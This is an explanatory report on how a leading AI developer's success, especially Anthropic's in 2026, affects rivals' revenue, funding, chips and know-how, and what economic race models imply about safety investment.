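# How One AI Developer's Success Affects Its Rivals and the Field

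## What success means here, and whom it can affect

A handful of companies train the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These developers sell to many of the same customers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and deal with the same governments, so one company's success usually affects the others. People who follow the industry disagree about how. Some think a successful developer helps the whole industry, because it shows that people will pay for AI and attracts customers and money that others can share. Others think it makes everyone rush, which they consider bad for a technology that its own makers describe as dangerous.

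The release of ChatGPT offers evidence for both camps. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI hurried to release it after learning in late 2022 that Anthropic, a younger company founded by former OpenAI employees, was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff to fast-track a competing product, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. Yet ChatGPT also opened the market in which Anthropic now makes its money. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the two companies' combined annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion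 at the start of the year. About $65 billion of the August total was Anthropic's.

### Kinds of success, kinds of effect

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "success", which can mean commercial, technical or reputational success, and a developer can have one without the others. Commercial success means revenue, customers and investment. Technical success means building models that can do what rivals' models cannot, or reaching a result that nobody had reached before. In November 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that Google soon produced new proofs too. Reputational success means being well regarded by researchers, customers, officials or the public, and Anthropic's depends heavily on its promise to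 put safety first.

A company can gain on one of these measures while it loses on another. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The episode is unlikely to have helped Anthropic's reputation for caution, but the company's revenue for the quarter ending that month was 47% higher than in the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

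A leader's success can have three kinds of effect. It can change its rivals' business, including their sales, funding, supply of chips and what they can learn from the leader. It can change safety investment, which is the staff, computing power and testing time that developers devote to making their models safe, and the revenue they forgo to do so. This includes the leader's own safety investment, since success brings both more money for safety and more people who want that money spent on something else. It can also change the talent and standing of the whole field, including universities and independent safety researchers. Even those with nothing to sell can lose staff to the leader or share in the public's distrust of it.

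These effects can work in opposite directions. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, an investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from the sale (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) suggested that the later rise in Anthropic's share price could bode well for OpenAI, which plans its own listing in 2027. Both may be right. A rival can struggle to raise money at first because investors prefer the leader, then benefit later because the leader's success has made stock market investors more willing to buy shares in AI developers.

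### Race to the bottom, race to the top

Arguments about safety investment usually assume one of two patterns. One is a race to the bottom. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready to sell and would like three months to test it, but many customers will sign with whichever company releases first. If each expects the other to stop testing after a month, each has a reason to do the same. Both then release with two months less testing and about the same customers they would have had anyway. This can happen even if neither is reckless or cuts testing first, because expecting the other to cut is enough. Altman's order in 2022 shows how an expectation can work, since OpenAI was reacting to a product that Anthropic had not released. But the order is only evidence about speed, and a faster release does not by itself mean that a test was skipped.

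A race to the top involves the same rivalry but a different reward. Suppose one developer tests longer than it has to and publishes the results, and a large bank, a sought-after researcher or a regulator prefers it for that reason. Its rivals now lose something by doing less, so they raise their standards to match. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this argument to defend his company's place at the front. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports two of the decisions he pointed to: Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

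In both pictures, developers watch each other and copy whatever wins. The pictures differ over what customers, staff and governments reward, which depends partly on what those people can see. Release dates are public, and so are frontier safety policies, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Outsiders have a much harder time checking how many hours engineers spent looking for dangerous behaviour before a launch. Developers can therefore race upwards on visible practices while racing downwards on hidden ones, and evidence about one practice may be a poor guide to the rest.

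### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading developers. xAI (owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX), Meta, Amazon and several Chinese companies are behind or level with them, depending on the measure. The order changes quickly. In June 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) put Anthropic in the lead, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be brief, particularly with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. By December, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) was describing OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", a down round being a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the previous one.

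No single developer leads on model quality. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had a poor reception, and one early tester whom Forlini quotes would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. The same tester highly praised OpenAI's computer-use feature, which lets a model operate a computer. Google's Neon model, released in late November, was already taking market share, according to data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December. A lead in capability may therefore cover only some tasks and may last only until the next release.

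Revenue seems a more reliable measure, and by that measure Anthropic appears well ahead. Nolan, citing the company's stock market filing, reports that its quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but had reached $11.6 billion by the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion by the third. Four quarters at that last level would total $68 billion. Forlini, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before and about 20% below the company's own expectations.

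But the companies count revenue differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon that rents out computing. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales. American accounting rules allow both methods. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion, roughly level with Anthropic in the third quarter. Anthropic has probably moved ahead since, given that its sales were still growing fast in the autumn and OpenAI's had stalled, but its lead is much smaller than in the headline figures. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in April that Anthropic's figures were inflated, while Anthropic told Reuters that it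 is the "principal" in these sales and its cloud partners are only distribution channels.

Losses separate the two more clearly than sales do. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing. OpenAI's operating loss for its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to the *Financial Times* figure that Landymore cites. Investors have reassessed OpenAI. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by the start of December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026).

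### Anthropic's stock market listing

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to list its shares. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) gives the figures for this initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price, for a value of roughly $1.75 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and broke the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June. Only SpaceX had previously debuted on an American exchange at more than a trillion dollars. At the time, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and the chipmaker Nvidia $3.6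 trillion.

These valuations should be treated with some care. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a first-day value $450 billion lower than the Associated Press does, although both use the same closing price of $97. The two reports must have used different share counts, about 13.4 billion and 18 billion. On the larger count, Anthropic sold little more than a twentieth of the company, so the price of a fairly small part sets the value of the whole. The share price has also been volatile. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) calls the period since the listing "two whiplash weeks" and a poor basis for judging it. On December 4 the shares stood 45% above the offer price, which values the company at about $2.2 trillion on the larger count. The record-breaking sale itself valued Anthropic at less than investors had earlier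 expected.

### The missing comparison case

Reuters opens its account of the rivalry by suggesting that without it "the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly". That may well be true, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The reporting can establish that Altman gave an order and that ChatGPT followed in two weeks, but not when OpenAI would have released a chatbot if Anthropic had never started on one. OpenAI might have released one a month later, in which case the rivalry changed little. It might also have taken two more years, or some other company might have gone first. Every statement about a leader's effect compares the industry as it is with an estimate of the same industry without its leader.

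The revenue figures fit three different answers to how much revenue OpenAI would have had without Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $65 billion and OpenAI about $40 billion, each by its own accounting. Anthropic's share of the combined total rose from about 30% to about 60% in those eight months, while OpenAI's own sales roughly doubled. If all of Anthropic's customers would have bought from OpenAI instead, OpenAI would have had about $105 billion, and Anthropic's growth was pure business stealing, meaning sales taken from a competitor. If none of them would have bought AI from anyone else, OpenAI would still have had about $40 billion, and Anthropic took no sales from it. If Anthropic's products taught companies to buy the kind of AI tools that OpenAI now also sells them, OpenAI would have had less than $40 billion, and part of its actual revenue is due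 to Anthropic.

Claims about restraint have the same problem. Amodei told CNBC on the day of the listing that AI progress had sped up as if a driver used to 60 miles an hour could now do 200, and that Anthropic had chosen to do 90 and use the surplus to build its models in the right way, which he calls pacing. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Both statements can be true, because a driver who goes from 60 to 90 has sped up while still holding back from 200. Outsiders can try to measure last year's speed, but the 200 is Amodei's own estimate of what his company could have done, and how much speed it gave up depends entirely on that estimate.

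It is also hard to separate the effect of one developer's success from other changes at the same time. OpenAI's trouble raising money came just after Anthropic's listing, but also after a weak model launch and during a general fall in AI shares, amid worries about spending and about tighter regulation following the American midterm elections. The investor who named OpenAI the biggest loser could not observe the same funding round without the listing. In an industry of several hundred firms, a researcher could compare those that faced a strong leader with those that did not. That comparison isn't possible in AI because there are only three or four developers at the front, all facing the same leader.

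Researchers therefore have to construct the missing case in other ways. They can model a race mathematically and remove the leader, or pay people to play a simplified race in a laboratory. They can study older industries, where some markets had a dominant firm and others did not. Or they can compare what one AI developer did before and after a rival pulled ahead. This last comparison is the closest to the subject, but it is also the most easily distorted by other events in the same weeks.

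## Rivals' customers, funding, chips and know-how

When one developer improves its products, its rivals may lose customers, but they may also learn from the improvements. For example, a bank might drop ChatGPT because Claude writes better code, and OpenAI's engineers might then study how Claude approaches a programming task and improve their own product. Economists call a benefit like this, which OpenAI gets without paying Anthropic, a spillover. Whether a leader's success leaves its rivals better or worse off depends largely on whether the spillover outweighs the lost business.

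### How economists separate the two effects

The two effects are hard to measure separately because the same companies often experience both. To separate them, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, relied on the fact that companies can share a technology without sharing customers. For example, a maker of medical scanners and a maker of games consoles might both depend on image processing. Research by one can help the other without taking sales from it.

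They measured technological closeness with patents. For each company they listed the share of its patents in each of several hundred technology classes, then compared the lists of every pair:

closeness of A and B = sum of (A's share × B's share) ÷ (√sum of A's squared shares × √sum of B's squared shares)

The result is 1 if both companies divide their patents the same way and 0 if they have no patent class in common. If A has half its patents in chips and half in software, while B has all of its patents in software, their closeness is 0.5 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.71. The economists then multiplied every other company's accumulated research and development (R&D) spending by its closeness to A. The sum of these products is the pool of research A could learn from. The same calculation using sales in each industry instead of patents gives the pool of research by A's competitors.

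In their sample of 705 American companies, a company's market value relative to its capital was 0.38% higher for every 1% increase in research by companies working on similar technology, and 0.08% lower for every 1% increase in research by its competitors. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), using 1,985 companies and data up to 2015, and got similar figures of 0.32% and 0.09%. They estimate that an extra dollar of R&D returned 14% to the company that spent it and 58% to the economy as a whole. On this evidence, research usually helps other companies more than it hurts them.

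The result is weaker for companies like AI developers. When a field becomes more promising, the companies in it may all increase their research and become more valuable, which would look like a spillover. Lucking and colleagues therefore used changes in R&D tax credits, which affect how much companies spend but have little to do with how promising a technology is. The estimated gain from neighbours' research fell by two thirds, to 0.10%, while the loss from competitors' research stayed at about 0.09%. If a company's technological neighbours are also its competitors, and both pools of research grow by 1%, its net gain is about 0.02%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

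Leading AI developers are in roughly this position, since they use similar methods and sell to many of the same customers. This makes them poor subjects for the method, which needs companies that are close in one respect and distant in the other. Older industries give mixed hints about which effect would be larger. Lucking and colleagues found that spillovers were 48% larger, and business stealing 38% smaller, in the ten years around the dot-com boom, and AI is in a boom too. But the 2013 analysis found the strongest business stealing in pharmaceuticals, where companies often launch close imitations of each other's drugs, as AI developers do with each other's products.

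### The same split in share prices

Financial economists similarly distinguish two effects that a company's failure can have on its rivals. They may pick up its customers, which is the competitive effect, but the failure may also be a sign that the whole industry is in trouble, which is contagion. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that contagion was usually stronger. When a company announced its bankruptcy, competitors lost 1% of their combined market value on average, and more in industries with heavy debts.

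Good news about one company can also raise its rivals' share prices. Bordeman, Kannan and Pinheiro (2018), in *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices*, studied announcements of mass layoffs, which investors sometimes welcome as a sign of lower costs. Rivals' shares rose 0.44% when the announcement was good news for the company making it and fell 0.60% when it was bad news. The effect came mainly from rivals with high growth opportunities.

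*Industry contagion in loan spreads* finds that lenders charge companies more in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy, but that the increase is smaller in industries with only a few large companies, where the survivors can gain market share. AI has high growth opportunities, which favour contagion, but also few leading developers, which favours the competitive effect. The general evidence therefore doesn't show whether good news about Anthropic should raise or lower OpenAI's value.

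### How an event study works

Most of these findings come from event studies, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose an event window, the days on which the news could have affected the price. They then use an earlier period, the estimation window, to learn how the share normally moves with the market:

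expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move, and β measures how much its return moves with the market's. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and researchers attribute it to the news.

On January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to R1, a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Suppose Nvidia's α was 0.1% and its β was 2. Its expected return was then 0.1% + 2 × (−1.5%) = −2.9%, and its abnormal return was −17.0% − (−2.9%) = −14.1%. If Nvidia's daily abnormal return typically varied by about 3 percentage points, this fall was nearly five times the usual variation, and chance would be a very unlikely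 explanation.

An abnormal return measures a change in what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. It also misses any news they already expected and cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news from the same day. OpenAI has no listed shares, so an ordinary event study of it is impossible. Anthropic's shares are listed, but two weeks of volatile trading is too little data to estimate a reliable β.

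### How markets reacted to AI releases

The early evidence is more about companies that use AI than those that develop it. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies returned 5% more than shares in the less exposed ones. The effect was stronger for companies with valuable data.

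Later releases had similar effects. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured companies' exposure to AI by how closely their share prices had followed growth in AI use. Around releases by frontier developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. When the economists adjusted for other known patterns in share returns, the gap shrank to 0.9% and was only marginally significant. A frontier release seems to be good news for some of the companies that stand to benefit from AI, but these results provide little evidence about how it affects rival developers.

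DeepSeek's R1 is a more relevant case because investors saw it as a threat to established companies. DeepSeek released it on January 20, 2025 as an open-weight model, which means anyone could download the trained model and run it themselves. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. It cost $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while o1-preview cost $60. DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of earlier research, and analysts later doubted it.

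Taboga compares the market's reaction with its reaction to Kimi K3, which another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026. His figures are plain price changes, with no expected return subtracted:

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
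| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia lost the most in January 2025, probably because R1 was evidence that developers could build good models with far fewer chips. Kimi K3 was not similar evidence of lower costs. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above that of several slightly weaker models. This time the biggest losers were Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sold similar models and had little other business. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops AI models but has large businesses elsewhere, hardly moved.

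The pattern is consistent with a competitive effect that is strongest between close substitutes. As Taboga says, it is only suggestive, because companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, the US-Iran conflict was also escalating and investors were already reassessing chip companies. Contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges that let people bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8% respectively after Kimi K3, but this is even weaker evidence because there may be few people trading them.

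Investors also seem to have been wrong about chips in January 2025. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models seem to have increased AI use so much that the industry needed more chips, although nobody knows how many it would have needed without R1.

### Did Anthropic's growth come from OpenAI?

Sales figures offer a more direct test of business stealing than share prices. Zhao, in the Chinese-language *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*, gives both companies' revenue for the first half of 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), a Chinese market report, adds OpenAI's third quarter. Together with the figures in Anthropic's stock market filing, they give the following picture:

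| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion | 45% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | 63% |
| Third | $17 billion | $10 billion | $27 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $12 billion between the first quarter and the third. OpenAI had less than $6 billion of quarterly revenue to lose at the start, and its revenue went up. Most of Anthropic's growth therefore cannot have come from money that customers were already spending at OpenAI. (The shares overstate Anthropic's position somewhat, because the two companies account for cloud sales differently.)

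Business stealing can also mean that a rival grows less than it otherwise would. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled while OpenAI's grew only 18%, as one would expect if new customers were choosing Anthropic instead. But in the third quarter, both companies' revenue grew by about half. OpenAI told investors that new models released in July had helped. It also told Forlini that annualized revenue from its business customers doubled that quarter. Business customers are Anthropic's strongest market, so Anthropic can't simply have been taking over a fixed group of them.

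By a rough calculation, OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2026 was perhaps $6–8 billion lower than it would have been at its 2025 growth rate. You and Bye report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 to $30 billion, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. OpenAI therefore ended that year at about $21 billion, up from roughly $6 billion. At the same growth rate, it would have reached about $46–48 billion by August 2026, but it reached a little over $40 billion, while Anthropic added about $56 billion. If the whole shortfall went to Anthropic, business stealing would explain only about an eighth of Anthropic's growth.

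That estimate depends on how fast OpenAI would have grown without Anthropic. Growth usually slows as companies get bigger, so some of the shortfall might have happened anyway. But demand for AI coding tools grew quickly in 2026, and without Anthropic's Claude Code, much of it might have gone to OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI would have grown faster than in 2025, and its true loss would be larger than $8 billion.

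OpenAI's position has worsened since the third quarter. On October 28, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, still described its revenue as accelerating, but by the end of November it had been flat for two months. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders attribute this to existing customers not spending more, so there doesn't seem to have been a mass departure to Anthropic. Still, a disappointing model probably loses a company more revenue when customers can buy a better one elsewhere, and many of them already use several suppliers. Borri and colleagues found that 70% of accounts on OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models, used at least two. Such customers can shift their extra spending to a rival without cancelling anything.

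OpenRouter's data also show that a developer can lose market share while its sales grow. Taboga estimates that the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (excluding any open-weight ones) handled 64% of the service's traffic in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. But their traffic grew nearly fortyfold over that period, because total traffic grew more than a hundredfold. Some customers did switch outright, such as the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and it attracts developers who want to switch models easily, so its customers are probably less loyal than most.

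New demand seems to explain most of Anthropic's growth up to September 2026. Business stealing was probably strongest in the second quarter and may have picked up again in the autumn.

### Investors' money

A leader's fundraising can draw money away from its rivals or make investors keener on the whole industry. In other industries, the harm to rivals seems to outweigh the benefit when a company lists its shares. *The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that competitors' share prices fall when a company completes an IPO and rise when it withdraws one. Competitors' operating performance also worsens after a successful IPO.

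Competitors' shares rise when a company cancels its IPO, even though a cancellation often suggests that investors have lost interest in the whole industry. This makes it less likely that competitors decline after a listing only because companies list when their industry is at its peak. Hsu and colleagues argue that the newly listed company gains an advantage because it has more money and because the banks that sell its shares have vouched for it.

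OpenAI's recent difficulties fit this pattern. According to 中财网, Anthropic raised $26 billion privately, on top of the money from its IPO, from investors including Microsoft, a longtime backer of OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI was struggling to complete its own funding round. But investors also have reasons to hesitate over OpenAI that are unrelated to Anthropic's fundraising. By 中财网's figures, which leave out some costs, OpenAI loses about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic makes a profit of 15 cents.

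OpenAI is not about to run out of money either. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion, and it expects to use up $45 billion this year. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. OpenAI's larger problem is its promise to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of 2029, which will require a lot of outside money unless its revenue grows very quickly.

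On December 4, when reports came out that OpenAI's revenue was flat, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Anthropic's shares barely moved. Investors may have expected Anthropic to gain customers from OpenAI's trouble but lose about as much from weaker confidence in AI generally. Nvidia's fall is hard to interpret because its chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

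Some of Anthropic's rivals also gain directly from its success because they own part of it. Alphabet and Amazon hold stakes in Anthropic and develop competing models, and Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. When Anthropic takes a customer from Google, Alphabet loses a sale, but its shares in Anthropic may become more valuable.

### Chips and computing power

Developers also compete for the chips they use to train and run their models. New chip factories take years to build, so in the short run one developer's large order can leave others waiting longer or paying more. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments and OpenAI's $750 billion tie up a huge amount of future supply. A smaller developer that can't afford to order years ahead could be supplied last.

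A shortage of computing power can prevent a developer from serving the customers its model attracts. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. This is poor evidence that leading American developers had crowded Moonshot out, because the immediate cause was its own popularity, and American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

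Over a longer period, a leader's demand can increase supply. Nvidia's revenue nearly doubled in a year, which could not have happened with a fixed supply of chips unless the whole increase came from higher prices. Scarcity can also push developers to find ways to use fewer chips. Technical commentators credit part of R1's low cost to clever engineering under the export controls, and because DeepSeek released the model openly, other developers could study and reuse what it had built. A leader's orders are therefore likely to do the most harm to small developers in the next year or two, and less once new factories open.

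### How rivals learn from a leader

Know-how can reach a rival through publications, products and people who change jobs. DeepSeek published its trained R1 model under a licence that allowed broad reuse, and described the training method. Over the following months, other Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, released strong open-weight models. OpenAI also released open-weight models, and Nvidia published training data and methods along with some of its models. Universities and independent researchers benefit too, because they can examine an open-weight model in ways that its developer would not allow with a closed one. In some theoretical models, sharing findings can slow a race.

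A rival can also imitate a product without knowing how its maker built it. The success of Anthropic's Claude Code showed rivals, at no expense to them, that companies would pay a lot for AI that writes software. OpenAI sells a competing tool, Codex. Zhao reports that Claude Code's success, together with slower growth at ChatGPT, made OpenAI rethink its strategy, and that OpenAI expects business customers to provide more than half its revenue by the end of 2026.

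A rival that copies a product does not necessarily win its users. Taboga points out that customers buy a whole service, which includes the software around the model, reliable computing and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. A company that has connected Claude Code to its internal systems would have to redo much of that work to switch. The effort of switching protects the leader for a while, though Lindy's move to DeepSeek shows that a large enough price difference can outweigh it.

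Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and tasks that take many steps. Kimi K3 later did best in the same areas. That fits the accusation, but every developer was working on those skills, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into the model.

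Taboga gives a reason to think that distillation has limits. A copied model learns from what the original did in situations that the original reached. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it may be in a situation that it has never seen, and it has not learned how to recover. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a task of T steps is:

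1 − (1 − ε)^T

If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 10-step task fails about 10% of the time and a 100-step task about 63% of the time. A distilled model could therefore do nearly as well as the original on short test questions but much worse on tasks that take a day.

Leaders can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy, and by blocking accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. But a follower can copy a rival's answers to get a quick start, then train its model further by letting it attempt long tasks and rewarding success. This would teach the model to recover from its own mistakes, and would cost less than starting from nothing.

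### How far behind the followers are

The gap between leaders and followers seems to be a few months, at least on public tests. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and R1 roughly matched o1 four months later. In July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score was comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 after Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so Kimi K3 was less than five months behind Opus 4.8.

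The gap may be smaller for some dangerous skills. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reportedly came close to Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting software security flaws. If so, the four months that Anthropic held Mythos back were a large part of its lead in that skill. But a follower that catches up on one skill may still be well behind on others, and if it relied on distillation, its test scores may overstate its abilities.

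Leaders can also respond quickly. A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Opus 5, which went to the top of the index. Some commentators think American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this, and Anthropic may have planned the release long before. If the commentators are right, followers are further behind than a comparison of released models suggests.

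## What race models say about a lead and safety

A lead of a few months could make the leader more careful, because it has time to spare, or make its rivals less careful, because they need to catch up. Researchers have studied both possibilities with mathematical models of a race in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Only experiments can show whether real people behave as the models assume, but the models help identify which facts about an industry matter. The models produce conflicting results on whether a leader's success makes a disaster less likely, because their assumptions differ.

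### A lead that leaves room for caution

An early model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

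A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team wins. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The runner-up is indifferent when:

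s − Δ = s × (1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The winner's safety level is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1.

A larger lead makes the winner safer because the runner-up would have to take more risk to overtake it. With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety level is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The runner-up could win only by lowering its safety level to 0.05, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.05, the same as letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2). With a lead of 0.6, the winner's safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

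The lead in this model is measured in units of safety, so a lead in months has to be converted. If dropping every precaution would save a developer ten months, a two-month lead is a Δ of 0.2. If it would save only three months, the same lead is a Δ of about 0.67. With e = 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.25 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. A short lead can therefore be enough for a high level of safety if the precautions take little time.

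Lower enmity makes the winner safer, as a larger lead does. When enmity is 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. But a leader's success could also increase enmity, for example by convincing rivals that coming second is worth very little. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the winner's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Anything that helps followers catch up, such as distillation, also makes the winner less safe by shrinking the lead.

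More teams usually mean smaller leads. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The average gap between the top two of n teams is then μ ÷ (n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

### How more information can raise the risk

Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. All teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when:

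s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n)

Again, the safety level cannot go above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and e = 0.8, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 27% |
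| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

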